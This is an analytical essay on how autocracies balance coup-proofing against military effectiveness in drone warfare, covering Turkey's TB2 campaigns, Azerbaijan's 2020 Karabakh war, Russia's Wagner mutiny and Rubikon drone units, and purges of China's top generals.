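Baykar, a family firm, makes the TB2. Its chief engineer, Selçuk Bayraktar, studied at the University of Pennsylvania and MIT. In May 2016, two months before the coup attempt, he married President Erdoğan's younger daughter, Sümeyye. Baykar also helps to train the pilots who fly its drones. According to Tuna (2024), in *Increasing Drones' Combat Effectiveness*, combat drone pilots train for around six months, after which the firm gives Turkish officers further instruction.

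This alone does not give the family command access, because the crews belong to the armed forces. But a firm that writes the software and knows the operators is better placed than most to notice trouble, and Erdoğan had more reason to trust it than a foreign supplier. Relatives can be dangerous, as Hafez al-Assad learned from his brother Rifaat, who commanded tanks outside the palace. Bayraktar is less of a threat because he manages engineers rather than troops.

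### A week over Idlib

On 27 February 2020 an air strike killed 34 Turkish soldiers in Idlib, the Syrian province where Turkey was backing rebels against Bashar al-Assad's army. Turkey responded with a week of drone and artillery attacks. Urcosta, in *The Revolution in Drone Warfare*, describes how these attacks worked. Turkish listening equipment located Syrian soldiers by picking up their mobile phones. Anka drones, another Turkish type, passed the locations to TB2s, which attacked. KORAL, a jamming system with a range of about 200 kilometres, interfered with Syrian radars from inside Turkey. The operators were in Ankara and the border province of Hatay.

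Turkey's defence ministry claimed Syrian losses of 3,473 soldiers, 93 tanks, ten air-defence systems, eight helicopters and three aircraft. The Syrian army seems to have lost somewhat more than 400 men, about an eighth of the claim. The two sides also disagreed about losses of the Pantsir, a Russian vehicle with guns and missiles designed to shoot down targets such as drones. Turkish sources said Turkey had destroyed eight. The Russian defence ministry said that Syria had only four in the province and that two were damaged. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, concluded that at least three had been destroyed. The Pantsir can fire without a human decision. If the Syrian crews were using that mode, the automation failed against slow drones supported by jammers, but they may have been operating it by hand.

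After the first two days, the Syrians stopped using phones and sent orders on paper. They deployed their first Pantsir air-defence vehicle to the province on 1 March. By a Russian count, Pantsirs shot down about ten drones within days, while American analysts put Turkey's losses at six. With Russian help, Assad's army retook Saraqib before a ceasefire on 5 March, but the strikes had stopped its offensive, as Turkey wanted.

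Idlib therefore shows that a recently purged military could use drones to do great damage for several days without risking pilots it could not easily replace. It is weaker evidence of Turkey's fighting power. Russia mostly stood aside, though its jets could have cleared the sky of drones. Tuna blames poor training for how easily Syrian crews gave away their positions, and the same army collapsed in eleven days in 2024. Turkey also still needed its remaining fighter pilots, who flew the F-16s that shot down the Syrian aircraft.

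In Libya in 2019, the Tripoli government was using Turkish drones against Khalifa Haftar, a commander whom the United Arab Emirates supported with Chinese drones and Emirati pilots. Tripoli lost almost all of its 24 drones. At the end of that year Turkey sent officers, air-defence missiles and KORAL jammers, and within months Haftar had to abandon his siege of the capital. Tuna, who works at Turkey's police academy, concludes that drones need skilled officers and electronic warfare to support them. Having drones was not enough for Tripoli, but because Turkey sent everything at once, it is unclear how much the officers contributed.

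### Azerbaijan's divided army

Azerbaijan's leaders had more reason than most to fear their soldiers. According to *Azerbaijan* (International Crisis Group, 2008), the fullest account of how the country controlled its forces, President Heydar Aliyev had watched mutinies bring down both his predecessors. In June 1993 a colonel, Surat Huseynov, marched on Baku, the capital, and the crisis brought Aliyev to power. Aliyev made Huseynov prime minister, suppressed Huseynov's coup attempt in October 1994 and put down a revolt by special police five months later. For his remaining eight years in power, he kept the army weak and left the same loyal defence minister in charge.

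His son Ilham, who succeeded him in 2003, had oil money and raised defence spending from $135 million that year to $1.85 billion in 2008, but he kept the forces fragmented so that no single ministry could threaten him. The army had about 67,000 men. Azerbaijan also had at least seven other militarised forces, including interior ministry troops, border guards and a national guard directly under the president. One local expert thought these might have another 100,000 men, though other estimates were much lower. Crisis Group described the forces as a whole as corrupt, internally feuding and accountable only to the president, and urged the government to start promoting officers on merit.

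There is less evidence about what changed over the next twelve years. In 2013 Aliyev replaced his father's defence minister with Zakir Hasanov, who had commanded the interior ministry's troops, one of the forces meant to keep the army in check. Najmaddin Sadigov, chief of the general staff since the 1990s, stayed in place until the war, dropped out of public view during it and lost his post soon afterwards. Aliyev seems to have made these decisions based on whom he trusted, and they give no sign that he had become less wary of his generals.

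The army was changing more at lower levels. Turkey had been training Azerbaijani cadets and officers since 1992, and from 2010 the two armies held exercises together. The German Marshall Fund's *Turkey's Overlooked Role in the Second Nagorno-Karabakh War* argues that this thirty-year effort contributed more to victory than either drones or advisers. Aliyev may have felt safer letting whole units train together when they did so alongside a foreign army whose government supported him.

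In July 2020, fighting on the border with Armenia, away from Karabakh, exposed the army's remaining weaknesses. Azerbaijan used advanced Israeli drones but lost twelve soldiers, including a major general, while Armenia lost five. About 30,000 people gathered in Baku to demand war, and some broke into parliament. *Technological determinism or strategic advantage?*, a comparison of the two Karabakh wars in the Journal of Strategic Studies, calls this the most serious challenge to Aliyev's rule. He launched the second Karabakh war ten weeks later.

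### Forty-four days

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan's borders, and its people were then mostly Armenian. By 1994 Armenian forces controlled it and a wide belt of Azerbaijani districts around it, and they fortified the front line over the next twenty-six years. On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked along the whole front line.

Azerbaijan first had to destroy Armenia's air defenses, which included dozens of Soviet-designed missile vehicles built to shoot down jets and helicopters. It converted An-2s, old crop-dusting biplanes, to fly without pilots and sent them over the front as bait. Batteries that switched on their radars to track the biplanes revealed their own positions, and TB2 drones, artillery or Harops then attacked them. The Harop is an Israeli aircraft that carries its own warhead and can circle for about six hours while an operator looks for a target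 through its camera. Whelan, in *The 2020 Nagorno Karabakh War*, an article in the Royal Air Force's journal, adds that Azerbaijan reportedly also had KORAL, a Turkish radar-jamming system, which would explain why many batteries were destroyed with their radars turning and without having fired.

The Armenian batteries also could not share radar data, so Azerbaijan could blind and destroy them one at a time. Iraq's network in 1991 did share information, but only through a few centres, and it failed when bombs hit them. Armenia had placed dummy launchers beside its real ones. These might have fooled a jet pilot with seconds to choose, but a drone crew could watch until it could tell which were real.

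Fighters would have shot down the TB2s easily, but the four modern Su-30s Armenia had just bought from Russia never joined the battle. Turkish F-16s had stayed in Azerbaijan after an exercise that summer, probably as a warning. Russia, Armenia's ally, declined to intervene. One Russian-made jammer that Armenia used against drones did not work, according to Armenia's prime minister, and another arrived late. In October several TB2s reportedly crashed near a Russian base in Armenia that had a more powerful jammer, which suggests the war might have gone differently if Russia had lent it to Armenia.

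Once the batteries were gone, the drones attacked tanks, guns and trucks. They also spotted targets for the artillery, which often did the killing. Few roads led through the mountains to the front, so drones and shells hit Armenian reserves on the way and broke up counterattacks before they began. Soldiers stood in groups in the open, apparently unaware that anyone was watching.

Armenian positions held in the mountainous north. Azerbaijan broke through only after about two weeks, on the flat ground in the south-east near Jabrayil. The Armenians had built little behind their main line to fall back on. The first wave in the south-east often consisted of Syrian fighters whom Turkey had recruited. By one count, 541 of 2,580 died. *Technological determinism or strategic advantage?* attributes their use to Aliyev's fear that he could lose power if Azerbaijani losses were heavy.

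From there Azerbaijani troops turned north towards Shusha, a town on a cliff above both the regional capital, Stepanakert, and the road to Armenia. Tanks were of little use on the approach, so special forces went through wooded hills on foot with light weapons. They climbed up to the town and took it in several days of close fighting in early November, partly in fog that hampered the drones. Armenia accepted a ceasefire on 9 November. *Drones and Special Forces* (Rustamzade and Valiyev, 2022) names drones and special forces as the war's decisive factors, and special forces are included because of Shusha.

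Azerbaijan reported 2,783 soldiers dead. Armenia first reported 2,425 and later raised the figure to about 3,800. By either count, Azerbaijan's losses were close to Armenia's, even though it had nearly complete control of the air. Whelan thinks the slow advance and heavy losses reflect badly on Azerbaijani leadership, which analysts had usually rated below Armenia's.

### Who or what won the war

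Azerbaijan probably needed drones to capture Shusha in 2020, because the Armenian lines had been strong enough to stop everything else. In April 2016 it had attacked with ordinary artillery and a few Harop drones, and captured two hills. It had many more drones in 2020.

Azerbaijan may have gained Turkish personnel as well as drones. It received its first TB2s in June, July or August 2020, depending on the source. If a pilot needs six months' training, local crews could hardly have been ready by September unless they had begun well before the aircraft arrived. An expert quoted in *The Turkish "All-Inclusive" Package Of Military Service* says that Turkish pilots flew them, and Whelan mentions the same suggestion. Both governments denied that Turks took part in the fighting. Russian sources said that about 600 Turkish officers were in Azerbaijan, some of them running the operation's general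 staff. Russia had reasons to exaggerate Turkey's role, but the timetable makes it plausible that at least the pilots were Turkish.

Azerbaijan's officers can't have improved much in the ten weeks between the July 2020 border clash and the fighting in September, but Turkish aircraft arrived in that time, probably with Turkish crews and planners. This suggests that the Turkish contribution had a greater effect than thirty years of training alone, since the same training had preceded the disappointments of 2016 and that July. The comparison is rough, because the July fighting was a skirmish and Azerbaijan chose the time and place in September. The training may have mattered most at Shusha, where small units had to find their own way, and the Moshe Dayan Center in Tel Aviv credits officers trained in Turkey with notable success.

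Israel's share of Azerbaijan's arms imports is harder to measure. Insight Turkey's article puts it at nearly 70 per cent, while the German Marshall Fund ranks Russia as the largest supplier and Israel second. The two sources probably cover different years. The Israeli-made Harops hit some of the most valuable targets, including long-range missile launchers inside Armenia.

*Technological determinism or strategic advantage?* argues that equipment does not explain the outcome of the 2020 war. Azerbaijan also had more men and weapons in the first war, including an air force when Armenia had almost none, and it lost. In the early 1990s its politicians and militia commanders were fighting over Baku, and the country went through five defence ministers in about seven months. Armenia's leaders were united and had foreign support. By 2020 the positions had reversed. Armenia's new government, formed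 after the 2018 revolution, was replacing senior officials and quarrelling with the old elite, while Aliyev had a clear chain of command and Turkey's help.

That argument complicates the trade-off between loyalty and competence. Most accounts compare a coup-proofed army with one whose ruler faces no threat of a coup. Without coup-proofing in 1993, Azerbaijan would have faced more colonels marching on the capital in the middle of a war. Heydar Aliyev disbanded militias loyal to his rivals that autumn and created a single command, and the army's results improved slightly, though untrained recruits suffered terrible losses. Such controls can make a very disorderly army better at fighting, but they would hold it back once the disorder had gone.

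Armenian mistakes also gave the drones easy targets. Armenia's commanders had seen Harops used in 2016 and Turkish drones used in Syria and Libya, but they responded by buying more of the old missile vehicles they already had, this time from Jordan. In July the prime minister said the clashes had confirmed his view of the military balance. If the army had dispersed, camouflaged its guns and dug a second line, it would still have suffered, but it might have held out until winter weather grounded the drones.

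Calcara and colleagues make the broadest version of the sceptical case in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (*International Security*, 2022). They describe air warfare as a long contest between attackers who try to hide and defenders who try to find them, which drones have joined but not ended. A TB2 is slow and visible on radar, so a competent air defence can shoot it down, and it needs support from jamming, decoys, intelligence and artillery. They test the claim on Libya, Syria and Karabakh, and conclude that drones do not generally favour the attacker, let weak armies match strong ones, or make close combat obsolete.

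The evidence from all three wars fits this well. Missiles brought down TB2s in Libya before the jammers arrived, Syria began shooting them down within days, and close combat decided the battle for Shusha. Whelan similarly treats that war as a reminder of how much control of the air matters, and credits drones only in combination with other arms. Ukraine's TB2s did well against Russia in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion but suffered heavy losses once Russia organised its air defences.

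Whether or not war has been revolutionised, a ruler who fears his officers wants to know if drones can bring him good results without his having to make his own army skilled and independent. Calcara and colleagues' list of what drones need does not rule this out. Jamming, intelligence and target selection all take skill, but a few hundred specialists can supply it, and some of them can be foreign.

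### The skills that moved and the skills that stayed

Drones replaced fighter pilots in finding and striking ground targets. Azerbaijan kept most of its jets out of danger, and Turkey could strike in Idlib without risking pilots who took more than eight years to train. A drone crew trains for about six months, so it is easier to replace, and it works from a ground station, so it survives if the aircraft crashes. A TB2 crew is also less of a threat to its own government because loyal soldiers can surround the building it works in. In Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, a couple of dozen pilots attacked Ankara, and commanders on the ground couldn't stop them in the air.

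Drones also replaced some of the reporting. Azerbaijani headquarters could watch Armenian positions and its own troops on live video, so commanders depended less on what frightened officers told them. Azerbaijani infantry did not have to storm the Armenian batteries that TB2s destroyed, which reduced the political risk to Aliyev, because two earlier presidents had lost power after defeats at the front.

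The campaign needed very good planners to time the biplanes, jammers, drones and guns so that each arrived while the last was still having its effect. Iraqi tank brigades failed at the same problem in 1980. Azerbaijan seems to have solved it partly by borrowing staff officers from Turkey, whose president had just purged the army. Turkey had evidently kept, or quickly rebuilt, enough competent planners for a campaign like this, though that is little evidence of how its tank brigades or fighter squadrons would do in a long war. Borrowed officers are also available only while their government approves. When Azerbaijan attacked Armenia again in September 2022, Turkey gave only diplomatic support, and several hundred people died on the two sides without the situation fundamentally changing.

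The assault on Shusha depended on soldiers who could move for days out of sight of headquarters and improvise while fighting in a town. Soldiers with those skills are also the ones a president has most reason to fear in a coup, but Aliyev had to trust them. He still had coups in mind in April 2021, five months after the victory, when he opened a park in Baku to display captured Armenian equipment and spoke there about past attempts to overthrow him, as the Azerbaijani news agency APA recalled.

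## Russia: counterweight forces and the people behind drones

Russia has fought with drones in Ukraine for more than four years, mostly with its own crews, whereas Azerbaijan's drone campaign lasted forty-four days and relied on borrowed officers. President Vladimir Putin also had other forces watching his army long before the war in Ukraine. The war is the best available evidence of how many people an autocracy needs to use unmanned weapons on a large scale, and of how it tries to control those people.

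### The president's other forces

Before 2022, Russia had much of what Quinlivan found in Arab states. In 2016 Putin turned the interior ministry's troops and riot police into a National Guard that reported directly to him. He put Viktor Zolotov, who had run his bodyguard for over a decade, in charge. Estimates of the Guard's size usually exceed 300,000, and it includes a division with armoured vehicles just outside Moscow. Counter-intelligence officers from the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, served alongside army units but answered to their own headquarters.

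Wagner was a private military company that fought in eastern Ukraine from 2014 and later in Syria and Africa. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a caterer with Kremlin contracts, ran it, and its fighters trained next to a military intelligence base. It was useful to the Kremlin early on because it let Russia fight abroad without acknowledging its dead. It became a rival to the army only after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

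Russia's army was much less restricted than Saddam Hussein's. It held very large exercises every year, and its officers had no habit of staging coups. In August 1991 the defence minister and the head of the KGB tried to seize power but failed within three days, partly because some of their troops would not use force. On Talmadge's account, the ruler of a country with that history has less reason to restrict his army than Saddam had, so the damage to its effectiveness should have been milder.

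### Why the first invasion failed

Russia invaded on 24 February 2022 and within six weeks had withdrawn from around Kyiv. In *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them*, Bharadvaj and Woods (2022) compare the invasion with Iraq's invasion of Iran and argue that Talmadge's four practices weakened Russia's army as they had weakened Iraq's. Both rulers expected to win in days and so neglected supplies for a long war. Both also hoped to exploit political divisions in the country they attacked, but instead rallied its people behind the government.

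They also suggested that Russia might escalate to buy time to learn, as Saddam had done by attacking cities and shipping and using gas. That autumn Putin called up 300,000 reservists, and Russia began a long campaign of strikes on Ukraine's power stations. Both actions fit the prediction, although any government losing a war has reasons to escalate.

Nearly all the evidence in the article comes from Iraq, and Bharadvaj and Woods mostly assert the parallel with Russia rather than demonstrate it. They grant that regime type is only one of many influences on how well an army fights. The parallel is weakest for training, because Russia holds military exercises, and stronger for command and information.

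Poor planning alone explains a lot. Later in 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research body, reported that the Russians had planned to overrun Ukraine in about ten days and that many units learned they were going to war only hours beforehand. Egypt's troops also got short notice in 1973, but they had rehearsed their operation, unlike the Russian units. The secrecy need not have come from fear of a coup, since the Kremlin wanted to surprise Ukraine while Western governments were publishing its intentions. The planners also relied on intelligence that Ukrainians would put up little resistance. It is hard to tell whether strongman rule was to blame for the bad intelligence, because the officers who supplied it may have believed it or may have been telling Putin what he already thought.

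The other objection is that the Ukrainians fought well. RUSI estimated that the Russians north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one, yet they could not get past Ukrainian artillery and infantry who knew the ground. Putin was also president in 2014, when Russia took Crimea almost without a shot. Over the next eight years, Russia's army changed less than Ukraine's, so Ukraine's improvement probably accounts for much of the difference.

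Dividing its forces does seem to have hurt Russia in one case. In the first days of the invasion, a column of National Guard riot police drove towards Kyiv ahead of army units. The police were equipped to control crowds in a city the army was supposed to have taken already, and Ukrainian troops destroyed the column at Irpin.

### Wagner marches on Moscow

By late 2022 the Russian army was short of infantry willing to attack. Wagner recruited tens of thousands of convicts by promising them pardons, and in May 2023 it took Bakhmut after about ten months of fighting. Prigozhin said 20,000 of his men had died there. Wagner had its own tanks, artillery and a few aircraft, and its commanders used drone video to direct small assault groups. Putin later acknowledged that the state had fully funded Wagner.

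Success gave Prigozhin a national audience, which he used to accuse the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of denying his men ammunition. Putin let the quarrel continue for months. In June 2023 the ministry ordered volunteer formations to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Prigozhin mutinied a week before the deadline, acting first as Sudduth's argument would predict.

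On 24 June Prigozhin's men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, from which Russia was running much of the war, and met almost no resistance. Another column drove north and shot down several helicopters and a command aircraft, killing at least a dozen airmen. The column was about 200 kilometres from Moscow when Prigozhin accepted a deal brokered by the president of Belarus. He said he wanted to remove the two military chiefs but leave Putin in place. The march was a mutiny, but whether it was also a coup attempt depends on whether he was telling the truth. He died in a plane crash two months later.

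Hardly any army units joined Prigozhin's mutiny, but few tried to stop it. They behaved much like the armies in Paine's model that stand aside to see who wins. The National Guard, which existed to stop such a revolt, did not fight the column on the road. Its head, Zolotov, said he had concentrated his men around the capital. He later asked for tanks for the Guard.

Because of the march, Russia lost some of its best assault troops and removed General Sergei Surovikin from his post. He was close to Wagner and had organised the defensive lines that were holding back Ukraine's offensive that summer. As with Rifaat al-Assad's Defence Companies, the danger came from a force that was useful because it stood outside the regular chain of command. According to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), cited in Fakti.bg's *Kremlin failure*, the Kremlin then tried to bring informal units and their recruiting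 channels under the defence ministry.

### Rubikon

Russian drone warfare had also developed outside the defence ministry. Volunteers raised the money, and units that found a good method had no regular way to share it. In August 2024 Andrei Belousov, an economist who had replaced Shoigu as defence minister, set up the Rubikon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies to combine research, procurement, training and combat. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) gives the fullest account of the center.

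Rubikon paid its people about as much as special forces, could be choosy about recruits, and could take drone teams from ordinary regiments. It got equipment straight from manufacturers and told them what to change. The commander had seven deputies, and the post for political affairs included an FSB counter-intelligence officer. Six of the first eight detachments each served one of the army groups in Ukraine, and the other two came under Gerasimov's joint command. Rubikon therefore had much of Wagner's freedom to experiment, but under ministry control and without Wagner's tanks. Ukrainian soldiers who had fought Rubikon told the Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal that it stood out for its autonomy and received plenty of equipment to use as it saw fit.

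In early 2025 three Rubikon detachments went to Kursk, the Russian border region where Ukraine had held territory since the previous summer. They attacked the vehicles supplying Ukrainian troops around the town of Sudzha, and by spring Russia had retaken nearly all the ground. Rubikon's crews targeted Ukrainian drone teams and supply trucks well behind the front and largely left the infantry to others. *Inside Rubicon* says they played a key role at Kursk and had an immediate effect on the Donetsk front.

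Its results near Pokrovsk later that year were more modest. Russia concentrated several detachments there, and Ukrainian brigades nearby attributed some Russian advances to Rubikon because they could no longer resupply their forward positions. Russia took most of Pokrovsk and neighbouring Myrnohrad, but it could not exploit a deep infiltration near Dobropillia that August. The Foreign Policy Research Institute concludes that Rubikon has made defence harder but has not enabled a breakthrough.

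Rubikon's own figures are far more flattering. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's Rubicon center claims it ramped up kill rate of Ukrainian forces* (2026), the centre claimed to have hit 5.7 times as many targets in March 2026 as in March 2025. Its staff grew from about 1,450 to about 5,000 over roughly the same period. If the claim were true, hits per member would have risen to about 1.7 times the earlier level. But nobody outside Rubikon has checked the count, and the March 2026 figure may include more small drones and fewer vehicles.

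*Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* (2026), from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, credits Rubikon with successful attacks on supply lines and with introducing drones guided through fibre-optic cable. It concludes that Russia can mobilise resources quickly but struggles to keep innovating, while Ukraine's more loosely organised units adapt and strike at the centre's vulnerable points. *Inside Rubicon* also reports that expansion has lowered Rubikon's standards. Many of its new teams come from ordinary regiments, which lose drones that used to find targets for them. Ukraine had the same trouble when it enlarged its elite drone brigades.

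### From a plumbing merchant to a tank general

The ministry's larger project was the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones in the air, at sea and on land. Belousov announced it in December 2024, and in November 2025 an officer said it had been formed. Its first reported head was Yuri Vaganov, a businessman with no military education, though the ministry never confirmed his appointment. According to The Insider's Russian-language report on his successor, sources told the BBC that he was nicknamed Yura the Toilet because he had sold plumbing supplies before the war. He had become a major supplier of FPV drones, small attack aircraft that pilots steer by live video through goggles.

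Russian military bloggers disliked the choice of Vaganov. Verkkouutiset's *Venäjän droonijoukkoja johtaa "Vessanpönttö"*, a Finnish report, quotes one who blamed his poor drones for the deaths of pilots and another who attributed his rise to the patronage of deputy defence minister Aleksei Krivoruchko. These bloggers often have units and suppliers to promote. Still, if they are right, patronage put an untrained man in charge of the branch that most needed expertise.

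In August 2026 Putin replaced him with Colonel General Denis Lyamin, a career tank officer who had been chief of staff of the army group attacking in the Donetsk region. Putin called Lyamin one of the most qualified specialists in the field. Lyamin had experience of large operations and had shown that the Kremlin could rely on him. In 2023 he briefly took over the 58th Army after General Ivan Popov lost command of it for criticising the ministry.

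Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), drawing on an analysis by a retired Polish colonel, lists six brigades that answer to military districts or the airborne forces, and two in the reserve of the supreme commander-in-chief, Putin. This split could be counterbalancing, but it may be ordinary military practice. Soviet commanders in the Second World War also kept artillery and tanks in a central reserve to send wherever they were needed.

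### How many people fly a drone

"Unmanned" describes only the aircraft. The staffing tables in *Inside Rubicon* make it possible to count the people in one enlarged detachment of 474.

| Part of the detachment | Teams | People in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter FPV drones | 30 | 3 or 4 | 96 |
| Fixed-wing attack drones | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| Reconnaissance drones paired with strike drones | 8 | 7 | 56 |
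| Reconnaissance drones only | 8 | 3 or 5 | 28 |
| Everyone else | – | – | 230 |

The detachment therefore has 62 flying teams and between seven and eight people per team. "Everyone else" includes the commanders and staff, 29 people who find and jam enemy drones, radio operators, technicians, and specialists who prepare the warheads. Rubikon also has about 1,145 people in its headquarters, research departments, training and support, and some 3,900 in combat units. If the detachments share the support of those 1,145 people equally, each flying team needs about ten people in total.

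That number leaves out factory workers. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that Russian vocational students and about 200 young African women were assembling long-range attack drones at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. These workers pose almost no political danger to a ruler, but programmers are harder to replace. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps 2025) describes how developers on the Ukrainian side kept changing Delta while units were using it in battle, with new versions arriving within days. Delta combines reports from drones, satellites and other sensors for commanders.

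Drones also cannot occupy a town. Fakti.bg's *Bloomberg: Putin Is Running Out of Troops for the War in Ukraine* cites an analysis by The Guardian that found almost 116,000 recorded Russian deaths around Avdiivka and Pokrovsk. The Russians advanced some 39 kilometres there in twenty-one months, or about 3,000 deaths per kilometre. The figure is second-hand, and the deaths did not all fall within those months, so the ratio is only rough. But many of these men died while Russia had its best drone units overhead. Russia used drones to weaken the defence and cut off its supplies, then sent infantry on foot, under Ukrainian drones, to take the ground.

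Constant video has not ended false reporting. In November 2026 ISW assessed that Russian soldiers had filmed flag-raisings in the north of the Kharkiv region, possibly during earlier operations, to suggest an advance, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces have advanced in two areas of Donetsk Oblast*. There was also fighting in Kupiansk-Vuzlovyi, a town that Russia had already declared captured. Video lets headquarters see the front directly, but it also gives commanders a new way to exaggerate their success.

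### What automatic guidance adds

In February 2025 RUSI estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the place and the pilot's skill. That June Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served with a Ukrainian drone team, published his own count, in which 43 per cent of the team's sorties hit the intended target. When he included missions that the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming, the rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent.

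Jamming does most of its harm near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and approaches the enemy's transmitters. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, explained the remedy to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Some Ukrainian drones have software that can recognise certain kinds of target. If such a drone loses its link in the last kilometre or so, it keeps going and attacks by itself. It is autonomous over that stretch only if the software, not the pilot, picks the target.

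The best-known figures come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. She reported in March 2025 that automatic guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and that one or two drones could do a job that had taken eight or nine. Her account drew heavily on interviews with Ukrainian officials and developers, who had a stake in the technology, and it did not describe a controlled trial.

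The upper figure is hard to reconcile with the other counts unless conditions were good. Guidance that takes over in the last kilometre cannot help a drone that has already lost its way or run out of battery, or one whose warhead does not explode. If a quarter of drones fail for such reasons, even perfect guidance would produce hits on only 75 per cent of sorties. The gain is probably large where jamming is the main cause of failure and smaller elsewhere. Both sides change their jammers and software every few months, so a hit rate from early 2025 may not hold in late 2026. Kreps notes that public information about battlefield AI is limited, and she gives no measured effects for the cases she describes.

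If guidance made each attack drone four times as likely to hit, a Rubikon detachment could get the same number of hits with a quarter of its attack crews, and would need 120 fewer people out of 474. It would still need its scouts, commanders, technicians and radio specialists, and the infantry would still have to walk forward. In practice, a commander would probably keep all the attack crews and get four times as many hits.

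Fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming and keeps a pilot in control until impact. But the cable can break, and each drone still needs a trained crew within range.

Satellites can carry the signal much farther, but Russia was relying on a foreign company's network. In February 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*, Ukraine's defence minister persuaded Elon Musk to disable the Starlink internet terminals that Russian forces were using, some of them mounted on drones and ground vehicles. Russia lost much of its live picture of the battlefield because of one American businessman's decision. Weapons that need no link would protect a ruler against such a cutoff, but he could not call them back once his soldiers had launched them.

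### A selected force that became a mass army

A few thousand well-paid specialists should be easier to choose and watch than hundreds of thousands of infantry. Rubikon began at the smaller scale, but the drone branch around it is now much larger. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told interviewers that Russia's had grown from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by 1 May. Russia plans to have about 165,000 by the end of the year.

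Officially, the ministry still wanted a select group. Long War Journal's *Russian military launches recruitment drive for drone units* (2026) lists a preference for people with experience of aviation, reconnaissance, electronics or model aircraft, and an age limit of 35 for FPV pilots. Recruits would serve for one year and only in drone units. But UA.News' *In Moscow, conscripts are being offered contracts in the unmanned systems forces* reports that the branch recruited only 8,000 people in the first half of 2026, against a plan of about 80,000 for the year. If that figure and Brovdi's are both right, at least 20,000 of the newcomers by May had come from elsewhere in the armed forces. Most of the growth therefore came from soldiers already in the mass army, whom the ministry had little chance to vet again.

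Officials then put pressure on students. The Insider's *There's no catch* (2026) reports that the campaign moved into schools and universities over the summer, and UA.News cites reports that universities had orders to enlist at least 2 per cent of their students. dekoder's *Russland (zwangs-)rekrutiert Soldaten an Hochschulen* (2026) describes offers worth more than 50,000 euros for a year far from the front, with expulsion as the implied alternative. A presidential decree extends military contracts for as long as mobilisation lasts, whatever length of service the recruiter promised. The army first assigned one eighteen-year-old, Vladislav Gorbunov, to an assault company, and he died within months.

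Recruiting students for drone units is politically awkward for the Kremlin. Mark Champion of Bloomberg Opinion, quoted by Fakti.bg, argues that Putin has used up the soldiers he could send to war at little domestic risk, such as volunteers, prisoners and the rural poor. Drone units need educated young people, whose parents are more likely to live in large cities and have some influence. Students whose universities forced them to sign up also have less reason to be loyal than volunteers on special-forces pay.

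Even the select part of the force produced the personal following that officer rotation is meant to prevent. Colonel Sergei Budnikov, Rubikon's first known commander, left to take over the 50th Unmanned Systems Brigade, one of the two in Putin's reserve. About 600 of Rubikon's people went with him, according to *Inside Rubicon*, and the two units now compete for recruits. The most likely explanation is harmless, since a commander who has to build a brigade quickly wants people he knows. But a drone unit's skill lies largely in teams whose members know each other, so a ruler who scattered them to break up the following would lose much of the skill too.

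No Russian drone unit is known to have mutinied. Talmadge and Piplani found that coups are rarer during long wars, and most of these crews are hundreds of kilometres from the capital, so this is weak evidence of loyalty. Drone crews also cannot occupy a ministry, though they could help others do so or kill the people inside. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents launched more than a hundred small drones from trucks parked inside Russia and damaged bombers at several air bases. The FSB had not noticed the preparations. A disloyal Russian unit could attempt a similar attack without having to smuggle anything across a border.

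The ministry has already begun to loosen the controls it imposed after Wagner's march. ISW judged in late November 2026 that the ministry was again letting organisations close to the Kremlin recruit and train drone units, because its own channels had missed their quotas. One such unit is Pokrov, a battalion of young Cossacks and veterans that a state-backed Cossack society formed with the ministry's support. A private drone manufacturer teaches Pokrov's recruits to fly drones in a fifty-day course on an army training ground.

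## China: purged generals and AI for command

After Wagner's march on Moscow, Vladimir Putin removed one prominent general from his post. Xi Jinping, who leads the Chinese Communist Party, appears to have removed most of his top generals since 2023, although none is known to have moved troops against him. Over the same years his army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has been placing orders for artificial intelligence systems to help its headquarters plan and decide. Some analysts think the two developments are connected, because a leader who doubts his officers' loyalty and ability may hope that software can do part of their work. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the evidence comes from personnel records, procurement notices and the army's newspaper rather than from combat.

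### A commission of two

The PLA serves the party rather than the state, and Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which heads it. The commission had seven members in 2022, and by the end of January 2026 investigators had brought down five of them. They included Zhang Youxia, the most senior general and for years Xi's closest military ally, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the department that plans operations. That left Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

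Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, found that the authorities had officially purged 36 generals and lieutenant generals since 2022, and that another 65 were missing or potentially purged. These 101 officers include 41 of the 47 who were full generals in 2022 or reached that rank afterwards. Xi had personally promoted many of them. Of 52 key posts, only 11 had a permanent holder in February 2026, while acting officers filled 23 and 12 seemed to be empty.

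The larger group is based on guesses. Lin and colleagues listed an officer as potentially purged if he missed important meetings he should have attended, and at least one theatre commander who disappeared in this way later reappeared. But some of the guesses have since proved right. In February, the party had formally expelled only one commander of a theatre command, the regional headquarters that would run a war. In October it expelled the former commanders of two more, according to UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China's plenum*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report.

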